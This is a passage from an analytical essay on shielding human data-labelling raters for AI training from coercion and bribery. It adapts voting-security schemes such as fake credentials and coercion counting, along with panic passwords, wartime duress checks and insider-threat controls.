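Any system based on such a secret needs a safe way to deliver it. In the first version of TRIP, a registration system for internet voting, Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022) argued that voters have to register in person. At home, a coercer can stand beside the voter or make them use a device the coercer controls, so only a third party can guarantee their privacy. The 2005 protocol lets several registrars share the job so that voters don't have to trust any single one. But voters would then have to visit several offices and combine the results without a computer, which Merino and colleagues considered impractical.

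TRIP instead uses a single machine in a privacy booth, where voters may not use phones or other devices. To make a real credential, the voter scans a ticket and the machine prints a symbol and a code. The voter picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans its code, and the machine prints two more codes. To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first and the machine prints everything at once. The finished real and fake credentials look the same, so the voter privately marks the envelopes to tell them apart.

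The printed codes form a proof that the credential is real. The machine first commits to a value, the envelope supplies a random challenge, and the machine calculates a response. If the machine commits before it receives the challenge, it can realistically give a valid response only for a real credential. If it receives the challenge first, it can work backwards and produce an equally valid-looking proof for a fake. The voter knows which came first from watching the machine print, but can't prove it to anyone else.

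A coercer might order a voter to return with exactly three fake credentials and the real one. The voter can make a fourth fake and pass it off as the real one. Merino and colleagues also describe an optional extension for voters who expect to be searched as they leave. These voters can delegate their vote, for example to a political party, and walk out with only fake credentials.

### What happened when people tried it

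In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) tested TRIP on 150 people recruited in a suburban park in Boston. Each participant watched a video, registered at the machine, voted in a mock election and answered a survey. The researchers told 120 of them about fake credentials and used the other 30 as a control group.

Of the 120 participants, 96% understood what fake credentials were for, and 53% said they would create them in a real election. In the test, 92 people made at least one. Nine of them (10%) then failed to vote with their real credential when asked to. One had thrown the real one away. The other eight used a fake even though they had marked their envelopes clearly, and the researchers could not determine why.

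The study also suggests that pressure on voters is fairly common. The headline figure of 22% covers people who had experienced coercion or vote buying or knew directly of a case. It counts only the 33 such people among the 120 participants outside the control group, but divides them by all 150 participants. With the control group included, the total was 39 people, or 26%. Participants named family members as the source of pressure more often than anyone else. This weakens the case for re-voting, since a relative can often stay close until voting ends.

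These results show that most people can learn the method in half an hour. They are weaker evidence of whether people would use it under a real threat, when a mistake could be dangerous, or remember months later which credential was real. In *Votegral*, a doctoral thesis on the wider voting system, Merino (2025) acknowledges that practical versions of fake credentials and evidence of their usability have remained limited.

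Researchers also don't know how coercers would react. Merino and colleagues argued in 2022 that a coercer who believes a fake credential is real will probably stop making demands. But a coercer who has heard of fake credentials can never be sure a credential is real, so they might keep threatening the victim.

### A decoy account for raters

A developer could give each rater a real account and a decoy. Both would show the same kinds of task, accept labels and earn the same pay. A rater under threat would use the decoy in front of the coercer or hand it over, and use the real account when alone. The developer would exclude the decoy's labels from training. No developer or vendor is known to have tried this.

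The example of 100 raters, 80 of whom prefer answer A, gives an idea of the benefit. A coercer orders 20 of those 80 to choose B. Suppose a tenth of the raters with decoys confuse their two accounts, as in Boston. Suppose also that coerced raters use both accounts and the others use only one. An uncoerced rater who confuses the accounts loses a label, while a coerced rater who confuses them submits the forced label from the real account.

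| Situation | Labels counted for A and B | Fitted lead of A | Predicted chance that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion and no decoys | 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Coercion, no decoys | 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Coercion, everyone has a decoy | 72 and 20 | 1.28 | 78% |
| Coercion, 53% have a decoy | 66 and 29 | 0.81 | 69% |

Decoys would undo most of the harm if every rater had one, even with Boston's error rate. If they were optional and only 53% of raters took one, the benefit would be less than half as large. The vendor should therefore issue them automatically, which would also keep a coercer from treating a rater as suspicious just for having one. If coerced raters never found a private moment to use their real accounts, their true labels would be missing and the lead in the third row would fall to 0.99.

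Decoys would also make bribery less attractive. A rater could sell the decoy and keep working honestly on the real account. If buyers expected only one in four accounts on offer to be real, they would expect to pay four times as much for each real one.

The vendor would have to make real and decoy accounts indistinguishable in every respect. If only real accounts earned money, a payslip would prove that an account was real. A coercer could also give absurd answers to see whether the vendor suspended the account, so the vendor would have to suspend decoy accounts for careless answers too. The vendor would therefore have to pay people for labels that nobody will use, and ordinary quality control would become more complicated.

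Forced abstention is harder to prevent. According to Juels and colleagues, no system can fully resist coercion if the coercer can see who took part. A vendor that pays raters by the hour needs to know who worked, and anyone who obtains its timesheets can check whether a rater stayed away.

Decoys also fail when the outcome is public, as it was for the Facebook moderators in Nairobi and would be for an expert who decides whether a model goes on sale. Decoys therefore work best for bulk raters, the people coercers have the least reason to threaten.

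### Patterns of labels as signatures

A series of labels can identify the person who recorded it, even without a name attached. Juels and colleagues excluded write-in candidates from their voting protocol for a similar reason. A coercer could order a voter to write in a random string of letters, then look for it in the published results. Finding the string would prove that the voter had obeyed, and the vote would be wasted.

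A coercer could tell a rater how to answer the comparison that matters and also give them a list of 20 answers to enter for unimportant comparisons. Twenty choices between two answers can form 1,048,576 patterns. If 10,000 other raters answered those comparisons at random, the chance that any of them would match the list by accident would be about 1%. Seven labels on an eight-point scale would allow even more patterns. To recognize the rater's labels by this pattern, the coercer would need to see individual labels, through a leak or a published dataset, and know which ones came from the same rater.

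A decoy does not solve this problem. If the developer removes decoy labels before releasing the data, the missing pattern exposes the rater. If the developer leaves them in, outsiders who use the dataset will train on forced labels. A better defence is to separate each label from the rater's other labels and shuffle them all, as the 2005 protocol does with ballots. But the developer could then not remove a careless rater's labels as a group.

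Free text is worse, because a rater can use one unusual phrase in a comment to prove to a coercer that they wrote it. A developer could restrict raters to fixed choices, as the 2005 protocol accepts only votes for listed candidates. But much of the best-paid work now consists of writing criteria and sample answers, which fixed choices cannot replace.

### Renting out an account through trusted hardware

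A bribed rater may want to give the briber reliable control of their labels. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) describes how voters could do this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose programs even the computer's owner cannot alter or inspect. The voter runs a program inside it that creates their voting key and never reveals it. The program signs only the ballots that the briber allows and gives the briber proof of these restrictions. The voter can still use the same key for other purposes, such as spending their own cryptocurrency, so they give up little by selling their vote.

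This attack is practical. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) comes with open-source code for such a key store and for contracts that buy votes in online organisations run on a blockchain. In *Liquefaction* (2024), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built a wallet platform that breaks the common assumption that each key belongs to one person or organisation.

Kelkar and colleagues propose making voters prove "complete knowledge" of their keys, meaning that the voters can use the keys without restriction. In one version, the voter has to solve a puzzle within a time limit using a cryptocurrency-mining chip. The chip accepts only unencrypted data, so the voter has a chance to copy the key on its way there, and the briber can never be sure of exclusive control. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) offers a variant that needs a lot of memory, which gives better security against trusted hardware.

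Complete knowledge can restore the protection of re-voting, because a voter who has the key can always replace the briber's ballot. It is less effective with fake credentials, because trusted hardware that received the real credential at registration can still identify that credential to the briber. Kelkar and colleagues left this problem open.

Issuing raters' logins on paper, in a room without electronic devices, would probably close that gap, because no hardware would record which login was real. A threatened rater would have good reason to follow the rule against devices, but a rater who wanted to sell an account might smuggle in a phone. Only 59% of the Boston participants said they were willing to lock up their devices before entering a booth.

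### Who knows which account is real

Somebody has to know which labels to discard. If the vendor keeps the list of decoys, raters have some protection from outsiders but none from the vendor's managers or from anyone who steals its records. If the developer keeps the list, the vendor can collect labels from both accounts without knowing which ones count. This would help raters whose vendor presses them to please the client, if the vendor did not also watch their screens. Monitoring software like the kind Katya, the Mercor contractor, had to install could show the vendor both logins and when the rater used each.

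When the developer itself applies the pressure, someone else, such as an outside auditor, would have to keep the list and remove the decoys before the developer received the data. The rater would still have to trust whoever issues the accounts. Merino and colleagues found the same limit in elections. In TRIP, coerced voters must trust the registrar, while other voters can check the system without that trust. The researchers think this is probably unavoidable.

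Secrecy does not protect raters from a coercer who runs the whole database, because that person can look up the real account or change the labels without threatening anyone. Juels and colleagues similarly point out that a corrupt registration process would allow direct tampering with votes. Their protocol divides the power to decrypt ballots among several authorities and publishes a proof that the count is correct. A human feedback pipeline would need a similar division of control, and raters would need some evidence that their real labels had reached the training data.

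Raters would also need a way to detect a registrar who gave them two decoys and kept the real account. The Boston researchers tested a version of this fraud by programming the machine to print a fake credential when it should have printed a real one. Among the affected participants, 10% of those who saw the ordinary video reported the problem during registration, compared with 47% of those whose video warned about hacked machines. If raters were as alert as these participants and noticed the fraud independently of one another, a registrar who cheated five of them would go unreported 59% of the time without the warning and 4% of the time with it. The reports would have to go to someone other than the registrar.

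## The case for letting raters signal duress and for counting coercion

Decoy accounts are meant to let coerced raters record their true judgments. A more modest approach is to accept that a coercer will sometimes get the label they want, and try to detect this before a developer trains a model on that label. One way is to give raters a duress signal, which lets them covertly report that they are under threat. Another is to design the records so that interference leaves visible traces even if nobody reports it, a property called coercion evidence.

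### Passwords that carry a warning

Some burglar alarms accept a second code, such as the usual one with its last two digits swapped, that appears to switch the alarm off but silently alerts the alarm company. A panic password works the same way for a computer login. A threatened rater would log in with it, see the usual tasks and enter the labels the coercer wanted. The developer would set those labels aside, as it would with labels from a fake credential, but would also learn that the rater needed help.

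Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), examined when such passwords work. They assumed that the coercer knows how the system works and can watch the victim type. The coercer can also make the victim log in several times, or demand a list of passwords and choose from it at random. Under these conditions, how useful it is to have one real password and one panic password depends on the coercer's goal.

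Making the victim enter both codes would guarantee an alarm, so a burglar's best option is to demand both codes and enter one at random. This avoids the alarm half the time, but Clark and Hengartner thought the remaining risk of arrest would probably deter most burglars.

A simple pair of passwords gives no protection against a coercer who needs only one vote to count. The coercer can make the voter log in twice, with a different password each time, and vote the same way both times, so one of the votes will count.

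Clark and Hengartner proposed several alternatives. The first, 2P-lock, blocks an account for a while if anyone uses two different passwords within a set period. The lock works the same way whichever password came first, so it doesn't show the coercer which one was real. This would suit a robbery at a cash machine, because the robber has to leave before the account reopens. But an employer or relative could wait, or could lock the victim out on purpose. The method also fails if the coercer knows that the victim logged in normally shortly before, since any password that then triggers the lock must be the panic password.

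Against a persistent coercer, the victim needs a practically endless supply of panic passwords. Treating every wrong password as a panic signal is the simplest way to provide one, but it turns every typing mistake into a false alarm. In the 5-Dictionary scheme, the real password is a set of five dictionary words, any other five dictionary words are a panic password, and the system rejects everything else. A typing mistake usually produces something that isn't a word, so the user tries again. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives about 10²² combinations, so a victim told to write down ten passwords can invent ten and leave out the real one. In a similar scheme, 5-Click, the user clicks on one spot in each of five images, such as a particular face in a crowd, and signals duress by clicking on a different face.

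Clark and Hengartner did not test these schemes on users and called for studies that would. They also noted a weakness in any scheme that lets people reset a forgotten password online, because a coercer can demand the information needed for the reset. For important accounts, they saw no alternative to setting passwords in person, somewhere free from coercion.

Labelling has one advantage over voting and cash machines: developers rarely use a label the moment they receive it, so they can apply a warning to earlier and later work. If a single login with the panic password quarantined everything the account recorded that week, including labels entered with the real password, a coercer who forced the rater to use both passwords would gain nothing. Even a simple pair of passwords would therefore offer some protection, though developers would lose a few honest labels.

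Panic passwords are a poor defence against a vendor whose monitoring software can record what raters type, because a coercer who has watched a rater's ordinary logins already knows which password is real.

### Why most signals would be false

Coercion is probably rare, so even a small rate of accidental signals can outnumber the real ones. Suppose that one session in 2,000 is coerced and that 80% of coerced raters send the signal. Suppose also that raters send it by mistake in one ordinary session in 500. A million sessions would then produce these results:

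| Type of session | Sessions | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 500 | 400 |
| Not coerced | 999,500 | 1,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,399 |

Only 400 of the 2,399 signals, or about 17%, are real. Another 100 coerced sessions produce no signal. To make half the signals real, the developer would have to reduce false signals to about one in every 2,500 sessions.

Repeated signals are much stronger evidence. If the coercion lasts for two sessions and mistakes in different sessions are unrelated, about 99% of raters who signal both times are under threat. The second assumption is doubtful, because a rater who has mixed up the two passwords will probably do so again.

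The closest practical evidence concerns cash machines. In 2009 the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study emergency PINs, which would let a customer call the police while appearing to obey a robber. The FTC's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no bank had installed them. It therefore offered only indirect evidence and the opinions of banks, manufacturers and inventors, and FTC staff drew no firm conclusion about whether the PINs would work.

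Some of the indirect evidence was discouraging. Estimates of crime at cash machines range from one case per million transactions to one per 3.5 million. Even at the higher rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, only about one signal in 2,500 would be real. In the early 1990s Wells Fargo installed visible alarm buttons on several machines in Oakland, California. There were 500 alarms in less than six months, all false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. In Sharon Hill, Pennsylvania, most people who pressed such a button thought it would call a bank employee.

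False alarms are probably less of a problem for panic passwords than for these buttons, which any passer-by could press. The manufacturer later made its button work only after a customer had inserted a card, and told the FTC that false alarms had fallen sharply. Banks also feared that a customer struggling to remember a second PIN would provoke the robber. The FTC found no evidence for or against this. The danger may be smaller for a rater whose coercer returns over several weeks, since the rater has time to prepare.

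A false signal also does much less harm in labelling than at a cash machine, where it may bring armed police. If the 30,000 people who work for Mercor in a given week each had five sessions, they would send about 360 signals at the rates in the table, 60 of them real. The company would have to set aside about 0.24% of its sessions and make a few hundred discreet enquiries. A low share of real signals is therefore tolerable if the response is mild. The greater danger is that staff will stop taking signals seriously because five out of six are false.

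### How London ignored its agents' warnings

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into occupied Europe to organise sabotage. Its radio operators put agreed deliberate errors in their messages, known as security checks. If the checks were missing, London was supposed to suspect that the Germans had captured the operator.

In March 1942 the Germans captured Hubert Lauwers, an SOE operator in the Netherlands, and forced him to keep transmitting. He left out his security checks, confident that London would notice. London told him to expect another agent, whom the Germans captured on arrival. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) describes what followed, using then newly released government files. By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London. By October SOE had sent 56 agents to the Netherlands. German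 forces were waiting for 43 of them, and only eight of the 56 survived.

London's replies made matters worse. According to Lashmar and Staerck, it radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks," which alerted the Germans to the checks' existence. SOE did the same in France. *SOE in France*, Bross's (1967) review of two histories for an American intelligence journal, describes a captured operator who omitted his check and received the reply, "Why have you forgotten security check? Hereafter please include." He included it from then on, so London lost its only warning that he had been captured.

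Messages from SOE's agents in other countries often contained errors, so a missing check could easily look like another mistake. But this does not explain why London ignored the same warning for so long. *Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of a history by M. R. D. Foot, attributes the failure partly to wishful thinking and to growing pressure for results on people poorly equipped to deliver them. Some people suspected that London had knowingly sacrificed the agents to deceive the Germans, but Foot rejected this theory. The British government admitted mistakes but found no grounds to suspect treachery, according to *British Secret Service allegations* (Hansard, 1953).

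SOE's own inquiry found that people had raised serious doubts about the Dutch network as early as July 1942, and it criticised the failure to test them. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said that he had tested one operator by sending a deliberately garbled message that only expert codebreakers could have read. The operator's station answered it, which convinced Marks that the Germans were in control. His superior told him not to discuss the matter.

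A labelling vendor could have a similar motive to ignore warnings, because every signal it accepts may delay a delivery or leave it with fewer labels to sell. The supervisor in Nairobi who reportedly dismissed rebel threats was told about them openly, so a covert signal would not have solved that problem. People responsible for meeting delivery targets should therefore not decide whether a signal is real. The company could also send practice signals without warning its staff, and count how many they handle correctly.

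The comparison with SOE is weaker in one respect, because a vendor can usually reach a rater by another route, while London had few ways to contact an agent except by the radio it was supposed to distrust. The vendor can therefore investigate a doubtful signal without abandoning the person who sent it.

A duress signal also works only if the victim is present. Hermann Giskes, the German officer who ran the operation, later described replacing the captured Dutch operators with Germans, apparently without arousing suspicion in London (The Spectator, 1953). Someone who takes over a rater's account can similarly work without the rater, and has no reason to send a warning.

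### What to do when a signal arrives

These failures suggest a response in three steps:

1. The interface shows no visible reaction. It accepts the labels, offers the usual next task and credits the usual pay. Nobody sends the rater a message about the signal through the account.
2. The developer quietly quarantines the labels. It keeps them out of training and out of any published totals until someone has investigated, and also holds back recent labels from the same account. If it has already trained a reward model on some of them, it marks that model for retraining.
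3. Someone outside the rater's chain of management contacts the rater by a route they agreed on beforehand, such as a relative's telephone. This person asks when the pressure began and what help the rater wants. They do not call the police without the rater's consent unless there is immediate danger, because a visit could reveal to the coercer that the rater had sent a warning.

The rater should keep their job and pay even if the signal was a mistake. Otherwise people who are unsure whether a threat is serious will hesitate to signal. Quarantine also has an advantage over restoring earlier scores, which is what ICLR did after its leak, because it doesn't require an honest earlier judgment from the same person.

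A developer's reaction to a duress signal is harder to hide when one expert's approval decides whether a model goes on sale. If the developer postpones the release after a signal, the coercer can see the delay. Randomly delaying some other releases would do little to hide the signal. Suppose the developer delays one in ten approved releases that carry no signal, and the coercer initially thinks the expert is as likely to signal as to obey. After seeing a delay, the coercer could be 91% sure that the expert had signalled. It would be better to impose the same waiting period on every release. The developer would then have time to protect the expert and have other people repeat the evaluation, and could base any later refusal to release the model on their findings.

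All these steps depend on a trustworthy recipient. Clark and Hengartner assume that whoever receives the signal is not working with the coercer. If a vendor's managers are applying the pressure and the signal goes to the vendor, they will learn who has resisted. The signal, like the list of decoy accounts, would therefore have to go to someone outside the organisation applying the pressure.

### Counting conflicting votes

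Grewal, Ryan and colleagues, in *Caveat Coercitor* (2013), proposed a voting system that measures coercion without asking anyone to report it. It builds on the 2005 protocol by Juels and colleagues but removes the need for fake credentials. A coerced voter can hand over their real credential, or vote as ordered, and then cast a vote for the candidate they prefer. The authorities count the votes as follows:

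- If every ballot under a credential names the same candidate, they count one vote for that candidate.
- If ballots under a credential name different candidates, they count none of them and add one to a public total of cancelled credentials.
- If a ballot has an invalid credential, they ignore it.

Everyone can see how many credentials the authorities cancelled, but not whose. In the paper's illustration, about 4.2 million of 48.8 million credentials, or 8.7%, have conflicting votes. Officials and observers can compare the number of cancellations with the winner's lead and decide whether the result is safe. A coercer who wants to install a particular candidate can at most cancel the votes of people who resist.

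The total cannot separate real coercion from pretence. Grewal and colleagues therefore define coercion evidence by a range:

C ≤ N ≤ C + D

N is the number of cancelled credentials, C is the number of coerced voters, and D is the number of dishonest voters. If the authorities cancel 60 credentials and 10 voters were dishonest, between 50 and 60 voters were coerced.

A voter counts as coerced here only if someone used their credential to vote for a candidate the voter did not want and the voter also cast their own vote. A frightened person who obeys the coercer and never casts a free vote therefore doesn't count as coerced. The coercer's vote stands, and the coercion doesn't show up in the total. A dishonest voter is anyone who did not follow the instructions, including someone who made an innocent mistake.

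The method also catches what Grewal and colleagues call silent coercion, in which someone uses a stolen credential without the voter's knowledge. The voter casts an ordinary vote, the thief votes for someone else, and the conflict appears in the total. A box for reporting coercion would miss this, because the victim would not know about the theft. Because such thefts can be detected, the authorities can send credentials by post or email. Interception would cancel votes, but it would be noticed as long as the voters cast their own ballots and the thief chose other candidates.

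The published evidence must not reveal whether a particular voter resisted. Grewal and colleagues first considered a counting method that would have shown how many ballots each anonymous credential had received. A coercer could have cast 5,000 ballots with a victim's credential and then looked for a credential with 5,001. Their final method groups the ballots by candidate, then checks whether a credential appears in more than one group. It stops at the first conflict, so the coercer can't use the extra ballots to identify the victim.

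As in the 2005 protocol, voters need an anonymous connection and a device that the coercer does not control. At least one of the servers that shuffle the ballots and at least one of the authorities that hold the decryption keys must be honest. Other voters must also cast ballots that could account for what the coercer sees. The system is therefore unsuitable for a lone expert, because the coercer could easily tell that the expert's verdict had been cancelled.

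### A labelling example

A developer could apply the same rule to labels by letting anyone with a rater's login judge the same comparison more than once. Suppose 1,000 raters compare answers A and B. Sixty logins have some labels favouring A and others favouring B, so the developer cancels all the labels from those logins. The table shows two ways the remaining 940 raters could split, and what would happen if all 60 cancelled raters really preferred the same answer.

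| Counted labels for A and B | A's margin | If all 60 preferred B | If all 60 preferred A | Does A's win stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 and 410 | 120 | 530 and 470 | 590 and 410 | Yes |
| 490 and 450 | 40 | 490 and 510 | 550 and 450 | No |

In the first case, A's margin of 120 exceeds the 60 cancelled labels, so those labels could not have changed the winner. In the second case they could have, so the developer should collect new labels or leave the comparison out.

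The test assumes that the remaining labels are genuine. In the first case, if all 60 cancelled raters preferred B, only 30 more raters who had been forced to choose A, and had never recorded their own view, would produce a tie. A safe margin must therefore allow for some raters who obeyed the coercion.

A reward model also uses the margin of a win. With 530 labels for A and 410 against, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of 0.26, but the true lead could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.36, depending on what the cancelled raters preferred. The developer can be confident that A should score higher, but can't be sure how much higher. It could fit the model with both extremes and check whether the difference affects which outputs training would reward.

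Labelling also differs from an election in that voters know an election is taking place, but raters see only the tasks assigned to them. If a thief labels a comparison that the real rater never sees, there is no conflict and the thief's label counts. The developer would therefore have to keep each task in the rater's queue even after someone had completed it under that login. It would also have to exclude comparisons that it repeats to test consistency from its count of conflicts. If 5% of 1,000 honest raters changed their answer the second time, they would produce 50 conflicts without any coercion.

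Duress signals and counts of coercion complement each other. A count can reveal stolen accounts that no rater has noticed, but it does not identify anyone who needs help. A duress signal does identify that person, but only if they know about the pressure and dare to report it.

### Raters who fake coercion

A rater can imitate coercion by deliberately recording both answers. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of voters could do this to cast doubt on a close election. Whether it works under the margin test depends on which answer the fakers would otherwise have chosen.

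Suppose 1,000 raters would honestly split 550 to 450 in favour of A. If 60 who prefer B cancel their labels by recording both answers, the totals become 550 and 390. A's margin rises to 160, which exceeds the 60 cancellations, so the result stands. If 60 who prefer A do the same, the totals become 490 and 450. A's margin falls to 40 and the result fails the test, as it would have with only 50 cancellations. People who prefer B therefore cannot void A's win by cancelling their own labels. They would have to bribe A's supporters, take over their accounts, or bring in about 100 extra raters to record both answers.

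A fixed limit would be easier to exploit. If the developer rejected any result for which more than 5% of raters were cancelled, any 51 of the 1,000 raters could void the result, regardless of which answer they preferred.

Grewal and colleagues suggest making it an offence to vote deliberately for two candidates. They also suggest using other evidence, such as audit logs and information about voters' intentions, to estimate how much of the apparent coercion is real. Punishment would be a poor remedy in labelling because the developer would have to find out whose labels it had cancelled, which would expose real victims as well as people who faked coercion.

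A developer can repeat a comparison with different raters more easily than a country can repeat an election. Anyone who faked duress would then gain only a delay, though that might be enough for a competitor trying to hold up a model's release.

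## The case for vetting, separating and monitoring insiders

A duress signal helps only if a frightened person dares to send it. Security departments prefer measures that work without the victim's cooperation, and they have used them for decades on employees with access to money, weapons or secrets. They regard a coerced person as one kind of insider threat. On this view, an AI company can protect its raters with the routines of a well-run bank or nuclear plant, such as background checks, limited access and a second signature on important decisions, without any new cryptography.

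### Coercion as an insider threat

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) sets out widely used routines from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the US government funds. It defines an insider threat as the potential for someone with past or present authorised access to critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. It makes 22 recommendations, based on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents.

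A coerced rater has authorised access and may do harm, but acts neither maliciously nor by accident. An investigator with only those two categories may well treat the victim as malicious. The CERT collection also probably contains few coerced people. It includes only cases where a court convicted the insider or found them liable, and prosecutors may not charge someone who acted to protect their family.

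Gardner and colleagues assume that no organisation has the resources to prevent every incident, so it should decide what most needs protecting. In a human feedback pipeline, a few people can do far more damage than any one rater. Whoever writes the instructions can change how every rater judges, and the raters will apply a corrupt rule in good faith. Whoever settles disputes between raters may decide a large share of the data. At the 63% agreement rate reported in an early Anthropic project, a pair of raters would disagree on 370 of every 1,000 comparisons, and the adjudicator would decide all of them. Whoever holds the table linking raters to labels can tell a coercer whom to threaten and who obeyed.

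### Why American spies betrayed secrets

The best evidence on why insiders turn against their employers comes from espionage cases. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, analysed 209 Americans for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Most had been convicted, and the rest included people who defected, died before trial or made a deal with prosecutors. Researchers worked out each person's motives from press reports, biographies and other public sources.

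| Motive | Spies for whom it was the only or main motive | Spies for whom it played any part |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 | 136 |
| Divided loyalties | 52 | 65 |
| Disgruntlement | 27 | 59 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 19 | 40 |
| Coercion | 5 | 11 |
| Recognition | 2 | 27 |
| Thrills | 2 | 25 |

Coercion was the only or main motive for five of the spies (2.4%) and played some part for 5.3%. All five began spying before 1980, although 141 of the spies began later.

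These figures understate how often coercion works on people who are targeted, because many spies volunteered. About 34 of the 68 who began spying before 1980 were recruits. If all five coerced spies were among these recruits, coercion was the main motive for about 15% of recruits in that period. But coercion was not the main motive for any of the roughly 54 recruits after 1980.

The sample also omits spies who were never caught and people who reported a threat instead of giving in. Herbig acknowledges that judging motives from written sources is subjective and that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest. A captured spy may claim coercion to win sympathy, which would inflate the figure. Even if the 141 later cases were a random sample of all spies, finding no coercion among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

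The percentages should not be applied directly to raters, because most of these spies could have reported a threat to American security officers, while the moderators in Nairobi say their employer dismissed the threats against them. The ranking of motives is probably a better guide. A labelling vendor should expect more bribery than threats, and should favour measures that work whatever the insider's motive.

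### What vetting can and cannot find

Vetting means checking someone's identity, history and finances before giving them access, and sometimes again later. It can exclude impostors and reveal debts or secrets that a coercer might exploit. It doesn't directly block any of a coercer's four demands, and a coercer can still threaten someone with a spotless record.

Vetting for ordinary raters is mainly identity checks, because vendors recruit too many people to investigate each one thoroughly. These checks can fail because the person who passes may not be the person who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement included a screenshot of a dashboard associated with Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI. Repeated face scans make bought accounts harder to use. They also hinder a coercer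 who has taken over a rater's account, though the coercer can still force the rater to sit for each scan.

Companies can afford deeper checks on the few people who write instructions, settle disputes or hold the linking table, but the case of James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, suggests they shouldn't expect too much from those checks. According to Herbig, Fondren began writing paid reports for a Chinese contact in 1997 through a friend, Tai Shen Kuo. In 2001 he returned to government work and regained his Top Secret clearance, and he kept writing the reports until 2008. The FBI discovered Kuo through another suspect's address book, and it began investigating Fondren because it happened to arrest Kuo at his house.

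Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, warn against relying on background checks in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). One of their examples is the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. Opening the vault took two managers, so the robbers held both men's families hostage to force them to help. The gang escaped with about £26 million. No background check could have prevented this, and the rule requiring two people failed to stop the robbery and put a second family in danger.

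### Dividing access and decisions

Least access means giving people only the information and powers they need for their work. A rater needs to see the current task, but not colleagues' names or old labels. A coercer who takes over a rater's account can still corrupt that rater's future work, but learns little about anyone else. Raters also should not choose their own tasks, because a coercer could order them to look for comparisons involving a particular company.

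The table linking raters' names to their labels can also be split. Payroll staff need only names and hours, while quality-control staff need only labels and a code that shows which ones came from the same rater. A third person could hold the key that connects the two sets and use it only for a recorded reason, such as a report of a threat. A coercer who reached someone in payroll would then learn who the raters were but not how they had judged.

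Separation of duties prevents one person from completing a sensitive process alone. Raters do not check their own work, and whoever writes the instructions does not settle disputes about them. This makes it harder for a coercer to dictate a result, because someone else can reject a forced decision.

Two-person approval is a strict form of separation, in which neither person can act without the other. Suppose a coercer has a 10% chance of controlling any one approver, and the chances are independent. Requiring two approvals cuts the risk of a forced approval from 10% to 1%. But either person can then block a decision, so the risk of a forced refusal rises from 10% to 19%. A forced refusal would suit a competitor who wanted to delay a model's release. If a third person settled disagreements, both risks would be 2.8%.

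Those figures depend on the approvers being independent. The Belfast robbers attacked both managers together, and a boss who can dismiss two employees can threaten both at once. The approvers should therefore have different employers where possible, and the company should keep the second approver's identity secret until the decision is due. It could also give raters a list of recent changes to their instructions, so that anyone applying them could notice a rule that suddenly favoured one company's answers.

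### Rotation and compulsory leave

Banks often make staff in sensitive jobs take leave so that someone else does their work and may discover irregularities. The vendor could similarly move raters between projects. This would limit how long a coercer could benefit from controlling one rater, and anyone trying to influence a particular project would have to find a new rater to coerce after the first one moved. The vendor would lose some of the raters' experience on each project.

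Compulsory leave is more useful for adjudicators. Suppose an adjudicator would normally favour company A's answers in half of all disputes, but a coercer has forced them to raise this to 60%. A substitute handles the next 400 disputes, and the company compares them with the adjudicator's last 400. Chance alone would produce a gap of seven percentage points or more about one time in 20. A ten-point shift would produce a gap of at least seven points about four times in five, and a three-point shift would do so only about one time in seven.

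A large gap would justify having other people review a sample of the disputes without knowing who decided them. It would not prove coercion, because two honest adjudicators may interpret the instructions differently. The method assumes that the substitute is free from pressure and that the disputes are similar in both periods.

### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring compares what people do with what they usually do. A login from another country or a sudden change in working speed may mean that someone else is using an account. A vendor can also mix in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, to catch raters who stop paying attention. A rater choosing at random between two answers has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten gold questions right.

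A coerced rater who lies only about the comparison the coercer cares about can still pass all these checks. The table shows which measures help against each demand.

| Demand on the rater | Most useful measures | How the coercer could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Give a particular label | Separation of duties and limited choice of tasks | Dictate a few labels in cases where honest raters often disagree |
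| Label at random | Gold questions | Learn to recognise the gold questions and have the rater answer those correctly |
| Record nothing | Attendance records and a discreet enquiry | Give the rater a believable excuse, such as illness |
| Hand over the account | Face scans, device checks and least access | Keep the rater nearby to pass the checks |

Monitoring can also be slow. In Herbig's sample, 18% of the spies who began after 1990 remained active for at least five years, though this was half the share among those who began before 1980. A developer could train many models on corrupted labels in that time. Of the known ways investigators detected spies, about three-fifths involved surveillance or a tip. A vendor should therefore make it easy for colleagues to report concerns, as well as buying monitoring software.

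The most useful records to keep on people with unusual powers are probably records of how they used those powers. A log of every search in the linking table could show that a manager had looked up the raters who judged one company's model. The manager should not be able to alter this log, and someone outside the manager's department should read it.

### Confidential help for people under threat

The measures above make it harder for a coercer to use an insider, but give the insider little reason to ask for help. A confidential contact can change this, provided that people don't lose their jobs for reporting a threat. For a rater, help might be paid leave, a new account and advice on dealing with the police. An adjudicator could hand over disputed cases to a colleague without explaining why. Someone who has been offered money should be able to use the same contact, since a bribe may later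 be used to blackmail them.

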